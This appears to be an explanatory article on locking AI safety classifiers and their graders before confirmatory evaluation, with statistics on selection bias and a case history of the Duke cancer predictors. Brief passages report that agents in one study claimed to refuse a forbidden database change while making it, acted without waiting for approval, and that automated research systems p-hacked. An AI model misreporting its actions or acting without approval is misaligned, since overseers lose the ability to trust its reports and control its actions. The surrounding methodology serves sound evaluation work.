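# Locking a classifier of hazardous AI outputs before the evaluation that tests it

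## What is locked, and what the later evaluation tests

In AI safety testing, a context classifier is a rule that predicts whether a language model will produce a hazardous output, based on the prompt and the setting in which it arrives. Developers build these rules from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A rule built this way is shaped to fit the cases it came from, so to learn whether it works on others, developers have to stop changing it and try it on new cases. Locking means freezing every part of the rule and its scoring procedure so that any later change is visible.

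A hazardous output is a response or action that meets the evaluators' own written definition of harm. The deployment context is everything around a request that can change the response: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the tools the model can use, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the type of user. For example, the same model may answer a question about drug doses differently in a pharmacist's reference tool than in a homework app.

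### Red teaming as exploration

Red teaming began in military war games, where one group played the enemy, and later spread to computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Besides specialist teams, *Reality Check* (2025) lists public events, in which ordinary people attack a system under controlled conditions, and automated red teaming, in which software generates the hostile prompts. Red teaming has an advantage over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, because testers can react to what they see.

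That freedom also makes the results a poor sample. A tester who gets a forbidden answer by framing the request as a scene in a novel will try twenty more novels. If those work too, the results include twenty-one cases of the same trick, none drawn at random from what users ask. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, 20 of whom treated the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. One complained that the well-known dataset BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most entries reword the same one. Most of the 22 were doctoral students, so the count is weak evidence about company red teams, though the temptation to follow up a success is presumably the same there. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points to another habit, ending exercises as soon as harmful content appears.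 The record then contains little evidence of what the model would have done with the next request, or with the same request a second time.

A file of 1,000 attempts with 300 hazardous outputs therefore gives no estimate of how often real users will meet one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, can support a conclusion about a system's safety only if somebody has specified the population of attacks it represents. A file with no hazardous outputs would not show that the risk is low either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against drawing that conclusion when a red team fails to find a risk, and adds that results can vary with the team's make-up, its instructions and the tools the model has.

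Developers can still use red teaming to find failures. The data it produces are exploratory, which means developers may read, re-sort and reuse them as often as they like while building the classifier, but cannot cite them as proof that it works. For that they need a confirmatory evaluation, a test on new data whose hypothesis, measures, analysis and pass mark they fixed beforehand.

The line between the two is easy to blur. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change measured safety, ran small probes of 50 cases per condition and used them to inform the hypotheses it then registered for a second phase. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the second phase less of a prediction. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) kept the stages further apart. It piloted on 14 existing models, committed to a protocol on March 25, 2026,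 and ran its confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, which the team could not have studied in advance.

### The output grader and the context classifier

A confirmatory evaluation of a context classifier uses two instruments that are easy to confuse. The output grader labels the model's output as hazardous or not. It may be a person, a second model with written instructions, or both. The context classifier predicts the grader's label from the prompt and its setting, without access to the output.

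*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network; another starts listing steps. The grader labels the first answer safe and the second hazardous, although the request was the same.

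Suppose that the context classifier flags this prompt for a third model, and the third model declines but remarks that many people never change the password printed on the router. Whether the flag was right depends on the grader. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) reproduces the grader prompt from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful test requests. Its rules exclude vague or very short instances of the behaviour, but they count an answer that includes the behaviour alongside warnings. A developer could argue that the router remark counts or that it doesn't. If the grader's wording is still open at that point, the developer can revise it so that a false alarm counts as a correct flag, without changing the classifier. If only the grader is locked, the developer can quietly remove the flag on Wi-Fi questions after seeing the answer. The developer therefore has to lock both the classifier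 and the grader before the third model is tested.

How much the grader matters is clear from Mishra and colleagues' own checks. Two people labelled the same 1,050 responses; one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. Swapping one annotator for the other changes the number of hazardous outputs by more than a third, before anyone has altered a line of the classifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, deal with disagreement by keeping only the responses on which three judge models agree. That gives cleaner labels, but it also removes borderline cases, where a predictor probably does worst. (Their predictor reads the model's internal state after its first token, or word fragment, so it sees slightly more than the context.)

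When the model can take actions, the grader needs to see their effects as well as the transcript. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, let AI agents work in a simulated company database and compared the database before and after each run. One family of models said it had refused a forbidden change but made the change anyway. A grader reading only the conversation would have recorded a safe refusal. Results also varied when Khurdi repeated each task. On a task where the agent should have stopped to wait for approval, Llama 3.3 70B did damage in 12 of 16 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. The definition "will produce a hazardous output" is therefore incomplete until the evaluators state how many times they run each context and how many hazardous runs are enough to meet it.

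Identifying hazardous contexts requires grading the responses, because a prompt's label is a poor guide to whether the response will be harmful. Mishra and colleagues put about 6,000 prompts to seven models and found that the label on the prompt and the label on the response agreed in only 50.46% of cases. Part of that gap arises because some of their source datasets use "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions rather than a request for something harmful. The models also differed from one another, and that finding does not depend on the prompt labels. Of the 509 prompts that made at least one model respond harmfully, only 18 did so with all seven. A context classifier is therefore specific to a model, and locking it includes naming that model.

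### Reading the two-by-two table

Most context classifiers give each context a score and flag it if the score is above a cut-off. Mishra and colleagues chose each classifier's cut-off on one part of their data and kept it fixed for the final test. Graders can have thresholds too, but the team using them cannot always set those thresholds. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm and also returns a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI does not disclose the threshold behind the flag, so a team that used the flags could not lock it, but the team could record the raw scores and fix its own threshold.

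Once the cut-off and the grader are set, every case (one prompt given to one model) falls into one of four cells. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Mishra and colleagues report for DeBERTa-v3, a small text classifier, when it saw only the prompt.

| | Hazardous output | No hazardous output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 152 | 175 | 327 |
| Not flagged | 97 | 6,574 | 6,671 |
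| Total | 249 | 6,749 | 6,998 |

Sensitivity is the share of contexts with hazardous outputs that the classifier flags (152 of 249, or 61%). Specificity is the share of contexts without hazardous outputs that it does not flag (6,574 of 6,749, or 97%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged contexts that produce a hazardous output (152 of 327, or 46%). Accuracy would be misleading here because a rule that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time.

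Medicine uses the same table, with a screening test in place of the context classifier and a more authoritative diagnosis in place of the grader. Doctors used to call that diagnosis the gold standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* reports that many now prefer "reference standard", because the gold standards were themselves open to doubt. Any output grader's judgments are open to doubt too.

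Lowering the cut-off catches more hazardous contexts but also flags more harmless ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Positive predictive value also depends on how common hazardous outputs are, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains for disease. In the table, hazardous outputs make up 3.6% of cases. If they made up 0.5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 11%, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Red-team files usually contain a high proportion of hazardous outputs, so a predictive value computed on them will tend to be higher than in real use. Whether the later figure applies to real use depends on how evaluators draw the new data.

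### Locking and preregistration

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan of a study before anyone can see its results. It often accompanies locking, but either can be done without the other.

A company can freeze its classifier, cut-off and grader for a year but leave the evaluation unlocked by never announcing which test it will run or what score would count as failure. It could then run five tests and publish only the best result.

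A plan can also be made public before the instrument is locked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered forecasts in March 2026 of how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in use. The researchers then improved the procedure that generated the forecasts and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were outcome-blinded, meaning that nobody who made them had seen the results, even though the data already existed. Still, the researchers were free to change the procedure for six weeks after the plan became public.

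*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) explains that the whole specification needs locking because most criteria for judging language models are ordinary sentences, which are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. Its researchers committed everything to a version-control system, which records each edit, before any production data existed. They also pinned the exact version of each model, and their software stopped if the provider returned a different one. Tampering is still possible under such a lock, but it leaves a trace that outsiders can find if they can see the record.

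### What the classifier is for

How good the evidence has to be depends on how people will use the flags. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) studies rules of this kind, which it calls "assessors", and discusses three uses for them. Its experiments concern right and wrong answers to test questions, and it proposes safety as an extension.

The classifier's least demanding use is directing further testing. In the table above, testers who checked only flagged cases would find a hazardous output 46% of the time, compared with 3.6% if they picked cases at random. A wrong flag wastes an hour of their time, and they can reserve some effort for unflagged cases.

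A developer can also restrict the model in flagged contexts by refusing the request, passing it to a more reliable system or bringing in a person. Pacchiardi and colleagues show why this helps by comparing two self-driving systems. One predictably fails to detect pedestrians at night, while the other does better overall but fails at random. The first is safer because its owner knows when to take over. However, when a classifier triggers restrictions, its errors affect users. With the classifier in the table, more than half of the restrictions would apply to harmless interactions, and 97 hazardous outputs would still get through.

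The strongest claim a developer can rest on a context classifier is that the unflagged contexts are safe. Here the table is discouraging: 97 of the 6,671 unflagged cases were hazardous, about one in 69. Even a test that found none would prove less than it seems to. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from a security firm's laboratory, calculates how much. Let one hypothesis be that hazardous outputs occur at rate *p*, and the other that they occur at half that rate. After *n* independent trials without a hazardous output, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by the factor

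[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

At a rate of 1%, 138 clean trials halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. At 0.1%, the same formula requires about 1,385 and 4,600. At that lower rate, a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, would leave the odds at 77% of their starting value. The formula assumes that trials are independent, which is easy to violate, for example by testing twenty variants of one trick. A developer who wants to call unflagged contexts safe therefore needs many new and separate cases, and more of them the rarer the harm.

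No published AI study appears to have taken a context classifier through the whole process. Khurdi's comes nearest. He developed his method on four models, froze the criteria for each claim before touching three others, and ruled that any repair to the test software after one of those three had run would cost that model its held-out status. One of his favoured findings failed its criterion, and he reported that. But he was measuring how often agents do damage, and he locked no rule for predicting where. The full order of work would be:

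1. Write the definition of a hazardous output and gather exploratory data by red teaming.
2. Build the output grader and check it against human judgement.
3. Build the context classifier on the exploratory data and choose its cut-off.
4. Lock the grader, the classifier and the cut-off, and record the model version they apply to.
5. Register the hypothesis, the measures, the analysis and the pass mark.
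6. Collect new data, apply both locked instruments once, and report the result whether or not the classifier passes.

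## How results go wrong while the classifier can still change

The lock comes before the new data because a developer who can still change something after seeing a test result can usually make that result look better. This rarely takes bad faith. A careful developer who gets a poor score looks for bugs, fixes one and runs the test again, but nobody looks for bugs after a good score. False results arise in seven main ways, and the developer can prevent each one by locking a particular item in advance.

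### Picking the best of many classifiers

Suppose a developer builds 20 useless classifiers, whose flags are unrelated to what the model goes on to produce. The developer tests each at the 5% level, so each has one chance in 20 of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Readers who hear only about a classifier that passed don't know that they should insist on a stricter level. If the developer reports all 20 tests, readers can insist on 0.25% per test, which lowers the chance of any false success to about 5%.

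Classifiers that do work get inflated scores in the same way. Suppose all 20 have a true sensitivity of 80%, and the developer tests each on 100 hazardous contexts. The standard error of each measurement is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best of the 20 will show a sensitivity of about 87%. If the pass mark is 85%, a single classifier chosen beforehand would pass by luck 13% of the time, but at least one of the 20 would pass 94% of the time. On another 100 contexts, the top-scoring classifier will average 80%, because it only outscored the others by luck.

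Twenty is a small number of attempts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites earlier work in which automated research systems searched for a favourable analysis without being told to. A system that tried 1,000 classifiers of the same quality would find one that scored about 92%.

These figures assume that each classifier's errors are independent of the others', and in practice they won't be. Developers normally test all their candidates on the same contexts, and the candidates tend to fail on the same ones. If a dozen of the hundred contexts hide a dangerous request inside an innocent-looking document, perhaps all 20 classifiers miss all 12. The scores then lie closer together, and the best has less room to stand out. If ρ is the correlation between any two classifiers' errors, the expected best score is roughly

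0.80 + 1.87 × 0.04 × √(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.75, the winner's advantage halves and it scores about 84%. At a correlation of 1, every candidate gets the same score, so there is no winner to pick. The 64% also falls towards 5% as the correlation rises. But correlation doesn't make the scores more accurate. If the hundred contexts happen to be easy, all 20 scores will be too high, and only a different sample will expose the error.

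When the candidates differ in quality, choosing the one with the best score is sensible, and it may be the best. But its score will still tend to overstate its performance. To prevent this, the developer names one classifier and fixes its code and parameters before the test. A classifier that keeps changing while people rely on it has no single error rate to report, as doctors learned from the cancer predictors developed at Duke University in the 2000s.

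### Moving the cut-off, the grader, the definition and the cases

A developer can also keep the same classifier and, after seeing the results, change the cut-off score at which it flags a case. In the previous section's table, a classifier flagged 152 of 249 hazardous cases, a sensitivity of 61%. Suppose the pass mark had been 70%. The developer needs 23 more hits, and can get them by moving the cut-off to just below the 23rd-highest score among the 97 missed cases. If the plan set a pass mark for sensitivity alone, the extra false alarms don't count and the classifier now passes. Any classifier would pass with a cut-off low enough to flag everything. The new cut-off was chosen to fit these cases, so it may not catch 70% of the next batch. Fixing the cut-off as a number before the test prevents this.

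The developer can also reword the grader's instructions, as in the Wi-Fi example. If the new instructions lead the grader to label 40 of the 97 missed outputs harmless, sensitivity rises to 152 of 209, or 73%. The developer has to lock the grader's full instructions, its threshold and, if it is a language model, its version.

Dropping the same 40 cases as "ambiguous" gives the same 73%. Some exclusions are proper. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the author discarded 2,000 responses because the provider had answered with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. But reasonable exclusions can also change the direction of a result. When Gemini 3 Pro worked in a loop with simple tools, its measured safety on multiple-choice items fell by 1.6 percentage points if the author counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and rose by 0.6 if the author left them out. Both rules are defensible, so the developer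 needs to write one down before seeing how it affects the result.

The developer has similar freedom in defining the hazard, even when no one disputes what the model did. In Khurdi's approval task, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs. If that is the true rate, a set of ten runs will include at least one that does damage about 82% of the time, but most of the ten will almost never do damage. A classifier that didn't flag the task would probably be wrong if one damaging run in ten makes a context hazardous, and right if most runs must do damage. The developer must therefore lock the number of runs and the number of damaging runs required, along with the written definition of harm.

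### Stopping at a good moment, and predicting afterwards

In some tests, the developer grades a batch of new contexts, checks the result, and grades another batch if it falls short, with no fixed end. With a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%, nearly three times the intended rate. Five separate tests would raise it to 23%, but here each check reuses the earlier batches, so the errors are correlated. The developer can prevent this inflation by fixing the sample size in advance, or by deciding in advance when to check and setting a stricter standard for each check.

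In the last route, a classifier fails overall, but the developer notices that it did well on, say, coding tasks in Spanish, and writes the report as though the classifier had always been meant for those tasks. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. If the developer looks through 20 kinds of context, a useless classifier has a 64% chance of seeming to work in at least one of them. This figure assumes the results are independent, which is more realistic here than it was for 20 candidate classifiers, because each kind of context has its own cases.

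The developer needs to register a dated hypothesis as well as freeze the classifier, so that an explanation found afterwards can't be passed off as the original prediction. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the author had registered a prediction that different ways of wrapping a model in software would make no difference on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. One of the wrappers cut the share of truthful answers from 83.5% to 64.2%. The author later worked out the likely reason, which was that this wrapper hid the multiple-choice options from some of the model's calls. Without the registration, the author could easily have presented that explanation as the original idea. With it, the paper has to report a failed prediction, and it labels the follow-up experiment on answer formats as exploratory.

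### An experiment with tuned labels

The grader may be the easiest of these items to adjust, since it often consists of a language model and a page of instructions. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* examined how often such adjustments produce a false result and whether that result also appears with another model. "P-hacking" means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

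The researchers chose two labelling tasks with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be zero. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change anyone's diet, and the later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers imagined someone who wanted to find AI reviews, or to show that a diet had worked.

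The researchers ran 20 models from four companies, each under up to 11 configurations. In one prompt, they suggested that polished or generic wording could be a sign of AI. In another, they described the diet programme as promising. In other configurations, they kept the wording and changed the randomness of the model's answers, or gave it ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model to come out.

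On the reviews, 17 of 23 manipulated results (73.9%) failed to carry over, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the diaries. In the preregistered test, seven configurations had worked on GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration. Six of them failed on Grok 4.20, which was released after the registration.

Of the 184 valid diary results in the paper's table, 44 reach the 53% threshold, so a configuration picked at random would have missed it 76% of the time. Configurations that had just succeeded on the previous model missed it 73% of the time. Since success on one model barely predicted success on the next, most of the diary manipulations were probably luck. The threshold was also low, as a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses 31% of the time. The researchers calculate that significance at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reach.

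In the reviews, by contrast, 23 of 197 results (12%) reached the bar, and 26% of the manipulated results carried over. The numbers are small, but some of those configurations seem to have pushed the labels in a direction that the next model shared. A new test is therefore better at exposing results that won by luck than at exposing a slanted instruction. If a grader's prompt hints at the answer its developer wants, the hint will still be there after the prompt is locked.

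Simply waiting for a newer model would not give a researcher the same protection as committing in advance. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher who had committed to nothing could have searched for that configuration and reported only its result. The commitment also had little downside. When the researchers put real differences into the diary data, the next model confirmed them about as often as a second run on the same model did, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

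A context classifier predicts the behaviour of one particular model, so the method of testing on the next model doesn't transfer directly. The closer equivalent is to test the classifier on new contexts, labelled by a grader that the developer has already checked against human judgement and locked. A developer could instead promise to use the next model as the grader, but nobody would have checked that grader against human judgement.

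### A registered grader and a mislabelled test

A lock can also do harm by keeping a mistake in place. *Safety Under Scaffolding* contains one example of a lock helping and one of a lock doing harm, both from the same registered plan.

Its author gave six models the same test items in four set-ups. In the first three, the model answered directly, worked in a loop with simple tools, or revised its answer after a second copy of itself criticised it. In the fourth, called map-reduce, it split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers. The items came from four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Across 60,112 scored responses, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points compared with direct answering. The tool loop and the self-criticism set-up each lowered it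 by less than one point.

The registered plan named a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the grader for refusals. An earlier version of the paper instead used a cheaper scorer that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two graders agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 on 11,622 responses, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The author then compared five exploratory findings under the keyword scorer and the model grader. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The fifth held up more or less intact, as map-reduce cut needless refusals by 15.3 points under the keyword scorer and 13.7 under the model grader. Under the model grader, a 28.6-point drop in agreement disappeared, and DeepSeek's apparent softening on borderline requests changed from −14.2 points to +3.6. Under the same grader, the measured rate of information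 leaking into the sub-questions fell from 39.3% to 4.4%, and a division of the models into three types held only for clear-cut requests.

None of this proves that the language model graded correctly. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with it on about 95% of the responses they could be compared on, which is reassuring, but a third, GPT-5.2, regraded 50 responses from the refusal benchmark and reached a kappa of only 0.49. No humans regraded the responses blind. The comparison does show that two plausible graders can produce different findings from the same transcripts. The author was still able to use a grader he hadn't registered, but the registration made the switch a visible departure that he had to correct or explain. The current version goes back to the registered judge.

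The same plan registered 500 unsuitable items as a test of sycophancy. They came from a collection of questions about what a model knows about itself, such as whether it uses a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models). Answering them correctly requires recalling facts, and the questions contain no opinion for the model to flatter. The author realised this after data collection had begun, added a real sycophancy test through an addendum, and kept the original items as a control unrelated to safety.

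If he had kept strictly to the plan, the paper would have reported that map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 more resistant to sycophancy by 10.8 percentage points. On the real sycophancy items, the same set-up made the model less resistant by 16.8 points. The conclusion would have been backwards even though the registration date was genuine and the analysis followed the plan exactly.

A developer who locks a context classifier runs the same risk with the grader and the definition of harm. Most of the protection has to come before the lock, and much of it consists of reading responses next to their scores. In the scaffolding study, this kind of reading exposed a faulty text-matching rule that had produced a false gap of 48 points in the factual-recall scores. If the rule had gone into a locked grader without that check, the software would have repeated the error on every new case.

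If the mistake turns up only after the lock, the developer should correct it openly and also report the original result. Readers may reasonably trust the corrected result less, because whoever chose the new measure may already have seen some of the data. The corrected result is still more useful than a trustworthy answer to a question about self-attention.

### Whether a held-out test set is enough

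Machine learning already has a standard safeguard against these problems. Developers divide their data into three parts, then fit their models on the training set, choose among them on the validation set, and open the test set once, at the end. If they choose among the 20 classifiers this way, luck inflates the winner's validation score to 87%, but its test score is 80%, give or take ordinary error, because the test set played no part in the choice. The test set also prevents the choice of cut-off from inflating the final result, provided that the developer chose the cut-off before opening the test set.

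The rule depends on people opening the test set only once. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) asked six doctoral students to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, and had them write down their plans before training and again before testing. Afterwards they asked each student what they would do if the test score were lower than expected. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing again. Someone who does that 20 times is using the data to choose the best of 20 versions, so it no longer works as a test set.

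Six students' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of how often this happens. Their answers also raise doubts about registration, since all six had just filled in a registration form, and two of the three who would have reopened the test data thought they could keep updating the form as well. Rules and forms don't stop developers who don't see the point of them, so keeping the test data from developers works better. Hofman and colleagues describe competitions in which the organisers keep the test answers secret and score whatever the teams submit.

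Sealing the test set doesn't settle what the classifier is supposed to predict. In earlier work that Hofman and colleagues revisit, researchers predicted how often people would repost a message on social media. A model was right almost 100% of the time when it predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but it explained only about 35% of the variation when it predicted the number of reposts. Few posts reach ten reposts, so "no" is nearly always the right answer to the first question. A researcher could try both versions during training, keep the one that makes the model look better, and still open the test set only once.

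The high accuracy in that example is correct, but it misleads because accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. A researcher could have registered accuracy as the measure from the start. Hofman and colleagues concede that a registered plan can specify a measure that has little to do with success in real use. Registration stops a developer from choosing the measure by its result, but it doesn't ensure that the measure is a good one, as the sycophancy items showed.

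Their registration form has two parts. The first records the question and the measures before any training, and the second records the finished model before testing. A developer who registers only the finished model can drop the hazards that proved hard to predict and keep the easy ones. The test would still be fair, but it would support a narrower claim than the one the developer set out to make.

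The usual three-way split is even weaker for red-team data. A random split will put some of the tester's twenty-one prompts set in novels in the training set and others in the test set. The classifier's test score then partly measures how well it recognises a trick it has already seen. Hofman and colleagues list this overlap among the subtler forms of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model before the test. Even a split without this overlap shows only how the classifier does on more material from the same red team.

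The case for a held-out set looks strongest at companies that run AI models, which have plenty of new data. Even there, it could take a long time to discover that a classifier of hazardous outputs was fitted too closely to its test set. Hofman and colleagues expect registration to matter most where new data are hard to get, and they write that where data arrive every day, practitioners will probably discover such overfitting eventually. But if one interaction in 200 produces a hazardous output, somebody has to grade about 20,000 interactions to find 100 hazardous outputs, and by then those outputs have reached users.

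Whether a held-out set is enough, though, depends on where its labels come from. The worked example in Hofman and colleagues' form is predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Those answers existed long before anyone trained a model, so a developer can seal them in a file. But a held-out prompt has no label until someone decides how many times to run the model on it, runs it, and grades the outputs. A team can keep the prompts sealed for a year and still change every label on the day of the test by rewording the grader's instructions. A held-out set is enough only if the team also fixes the grader, the definition of harm, the exclusions, the number of cases and the hypothesis before anyone opens it, which amounts to locking the evaluation.

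## How cancer medicine came to require locked classifiers

Cancer researchers ran into the problem of the changing classifier about twenty years ago. Many chemotherapy drugs help only some patients, and doctors often can't tell beforehand which patients those are. In the early 2000s, laboratories began using microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and researchers built classifiers that predicted from those measurements whether a drug would work. Some of these classifiers were being used to help choose patients' treatment within a year of the first paper about them. After a group of these classifiers failed at Duke University, the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which funds much of the country's cancer research, specified when a classifier must be locked.

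### The Duke predictors

In 2006, a Duke group led by Joseph Nevins and Anil Potti published a method for predicting which drugs would work on a patient's tumour. It relied on a standard panel of 60 tumour cell lines (cells that laboratories keep growing) whose responses to every chemotherapy drug in use were already public. For each drug, the group picked the cell lines that responded most and least, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two sets, and built a model that used those genes to classify a tumour as sensitive or resistant. The group reported success with seven drugs. A follow-up study suggested that choosing treatment this way could have raised the response rate among breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

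Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, examined the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. They couldn't reproduce the results, and months of correspondence with Duke didn't help. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how they worked backwards from the published figures and files to find out what the Duke group had done.

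Most of the errors were simple. The group had tested its classifier for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukaemia samples and listed 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The public datasets it cited listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant. The labels on the training data were also reversed. A classifier that was accurate on reversed labels would recommend doxorubicin to the patients the drug wouldn't help. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.

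The gene list in the classifier for another drug, cisplatin, was off by one row, so each entry named the neighbour of the gene the model had used. Once Baggerly and Coombes corrected for this, the Duke software reproduced 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were the ones the Duke paper had singled out as biological evidence for the test, and the microarrays behind the cisplatin data didn't measure two of them.

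The follow-up study reported an AUC of 0.943 for its best single predictor. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient who responded a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348. They had to approximate some steps, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. When they ran the general method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

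### How changing versions hid the errors

Because the Duke group had no fixed version of its classifiers, a critic who found a mistake couldn't show whether it affected the classifier or only the file that described it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), an inquiry that the NCI requested, the group said nearly all the errors were clerical and did not affect the tests. The group published two corrections. The second replaced the doxorubicin file with a list of 95 samples, but 15 were duplicates, and six samples still appeared as both sensitive and resistant. Baggerly and Coombes compared 12 papers, figures, posted files and other sources that covered ten drugs. For every drug they could check more than once, the sensitive and resistant labels had swapped at least once.

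The way the group calculated a score changed too. Many patients receive several drugs together, and the group used three rules to combine the single-drug predictions. For one combination of four drugs, it added the four probabilities of response and subtracted their product. For a second combination, it took the larger of two probabilities. For a third, it added three probabilities, multiplied the sum by 5/8 and subtracted 1/4. None of these rules is standard, and Baggerly and Coombes had to infer them from spreadsheets and data. The follow-up study used the second and third rules, so it couldn't have validated the first.

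The first rule also gave every patient a value above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The group therefore rescaled the values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A patient's score then depended on who else was in the batch, so the same tumour could be above a cut-off in one batch and below it in another.

The cut-offs differed between breast and ovarian tumours, and the Institute of Medicine found no adequate explanation of how the group had chosen them. It concluded that the two validation studies couldn't have tested a properly locked classifier.

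Locking the classifier would not have caught every error, because some of the validation data were wrong. In one dataset of 133 breast cancer patients, 24 had the wrong outcome. The totals of 34 responders and 99 non-responders were still correct, because 12 responders were labeled as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders. A doxorubicin test passed on the corrupted data and failed on the correct data. A locked classifier would also have passed on the corrupted data, and only a comparison with the original records revealed the errors.

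### What happened to the trials

Three Duke trials used the classifiers to guide treatment. By July 2010, they had enrolled 127 patients.

| Trial | Drugs whose tests guided treatment | Patients enrolled (planned) | Terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | 47 (80) | November 2010 |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed, vinorelbine | 24 (117) | February 2011 |
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin, docetaxel | 56 (270) | November 2010 |

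The group had reported validating the cisplatin test on ovarian cancer, but the trial used it on lung cancer. In March 2008, five months after the early lung cancer trial appeared in the public register, Potti told the NCI that it was probably premature to use the pemetrexed test to sort patients.

Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes published their analysis and the NCI raised concerns. The university asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. They called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they couldn't find a description detailed enough to replicate it. They also believed, wrongly, that no trial was using the pemetrexed test. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke evidence that validation samples were mislabelled, but the university withheld it from the reviewers because it might "bias" them. The trials resumed in February 2010.

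The NCI then obtained the data and code for the cisplatin test and couldn't reproduce the results. Duke suspended the trials again in July, and in October it told the NCI that several of the validation datasets were corrupted. With the correct measurements for one of them, the link between the test's predictions and the cells' response to the drug disappeared. Duke ended the trials, and the group retracted its main papers.

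A different trial had more safely handled another of the group's tests, which scored the risk of patients with lung cancer. The NCI had doubts about that test and insisted that it not direct treatment, and the trial kept the results blinded. When the NCI later found that it couldn't reproduce the evidence for this test either, no patient's treatment had depended on it. An AI developer could similarly record a context classifier's flags for a while without acting on them.

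### The order the Institute of Medicine recommended

In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the NCI's director about the Duke trials. The inquiry that followed recommended a fixed order of work, which the Institute of Medicine sets out for "omics" tests, meaning tests based on large sets of biological measurements such as gene activity:

1. **Discovery.** Researchers build the classifier, write down every computation and lock it. They then confirm it on independent samples, where possible without seeing the patients' outcomes until they have applied the classifier.
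2. **Test validation.** A certified clinical laboratory turns the classifier into a working test. It checks that the test measures reliably and that the results match the patients' condition or response.
3. **The "bright line".** Before any trial of the test's usefulness, the researchers lock the whole test, including the laboratory methods.
4. **Clinical use.** A trial examines whether using the test makes patients better off.

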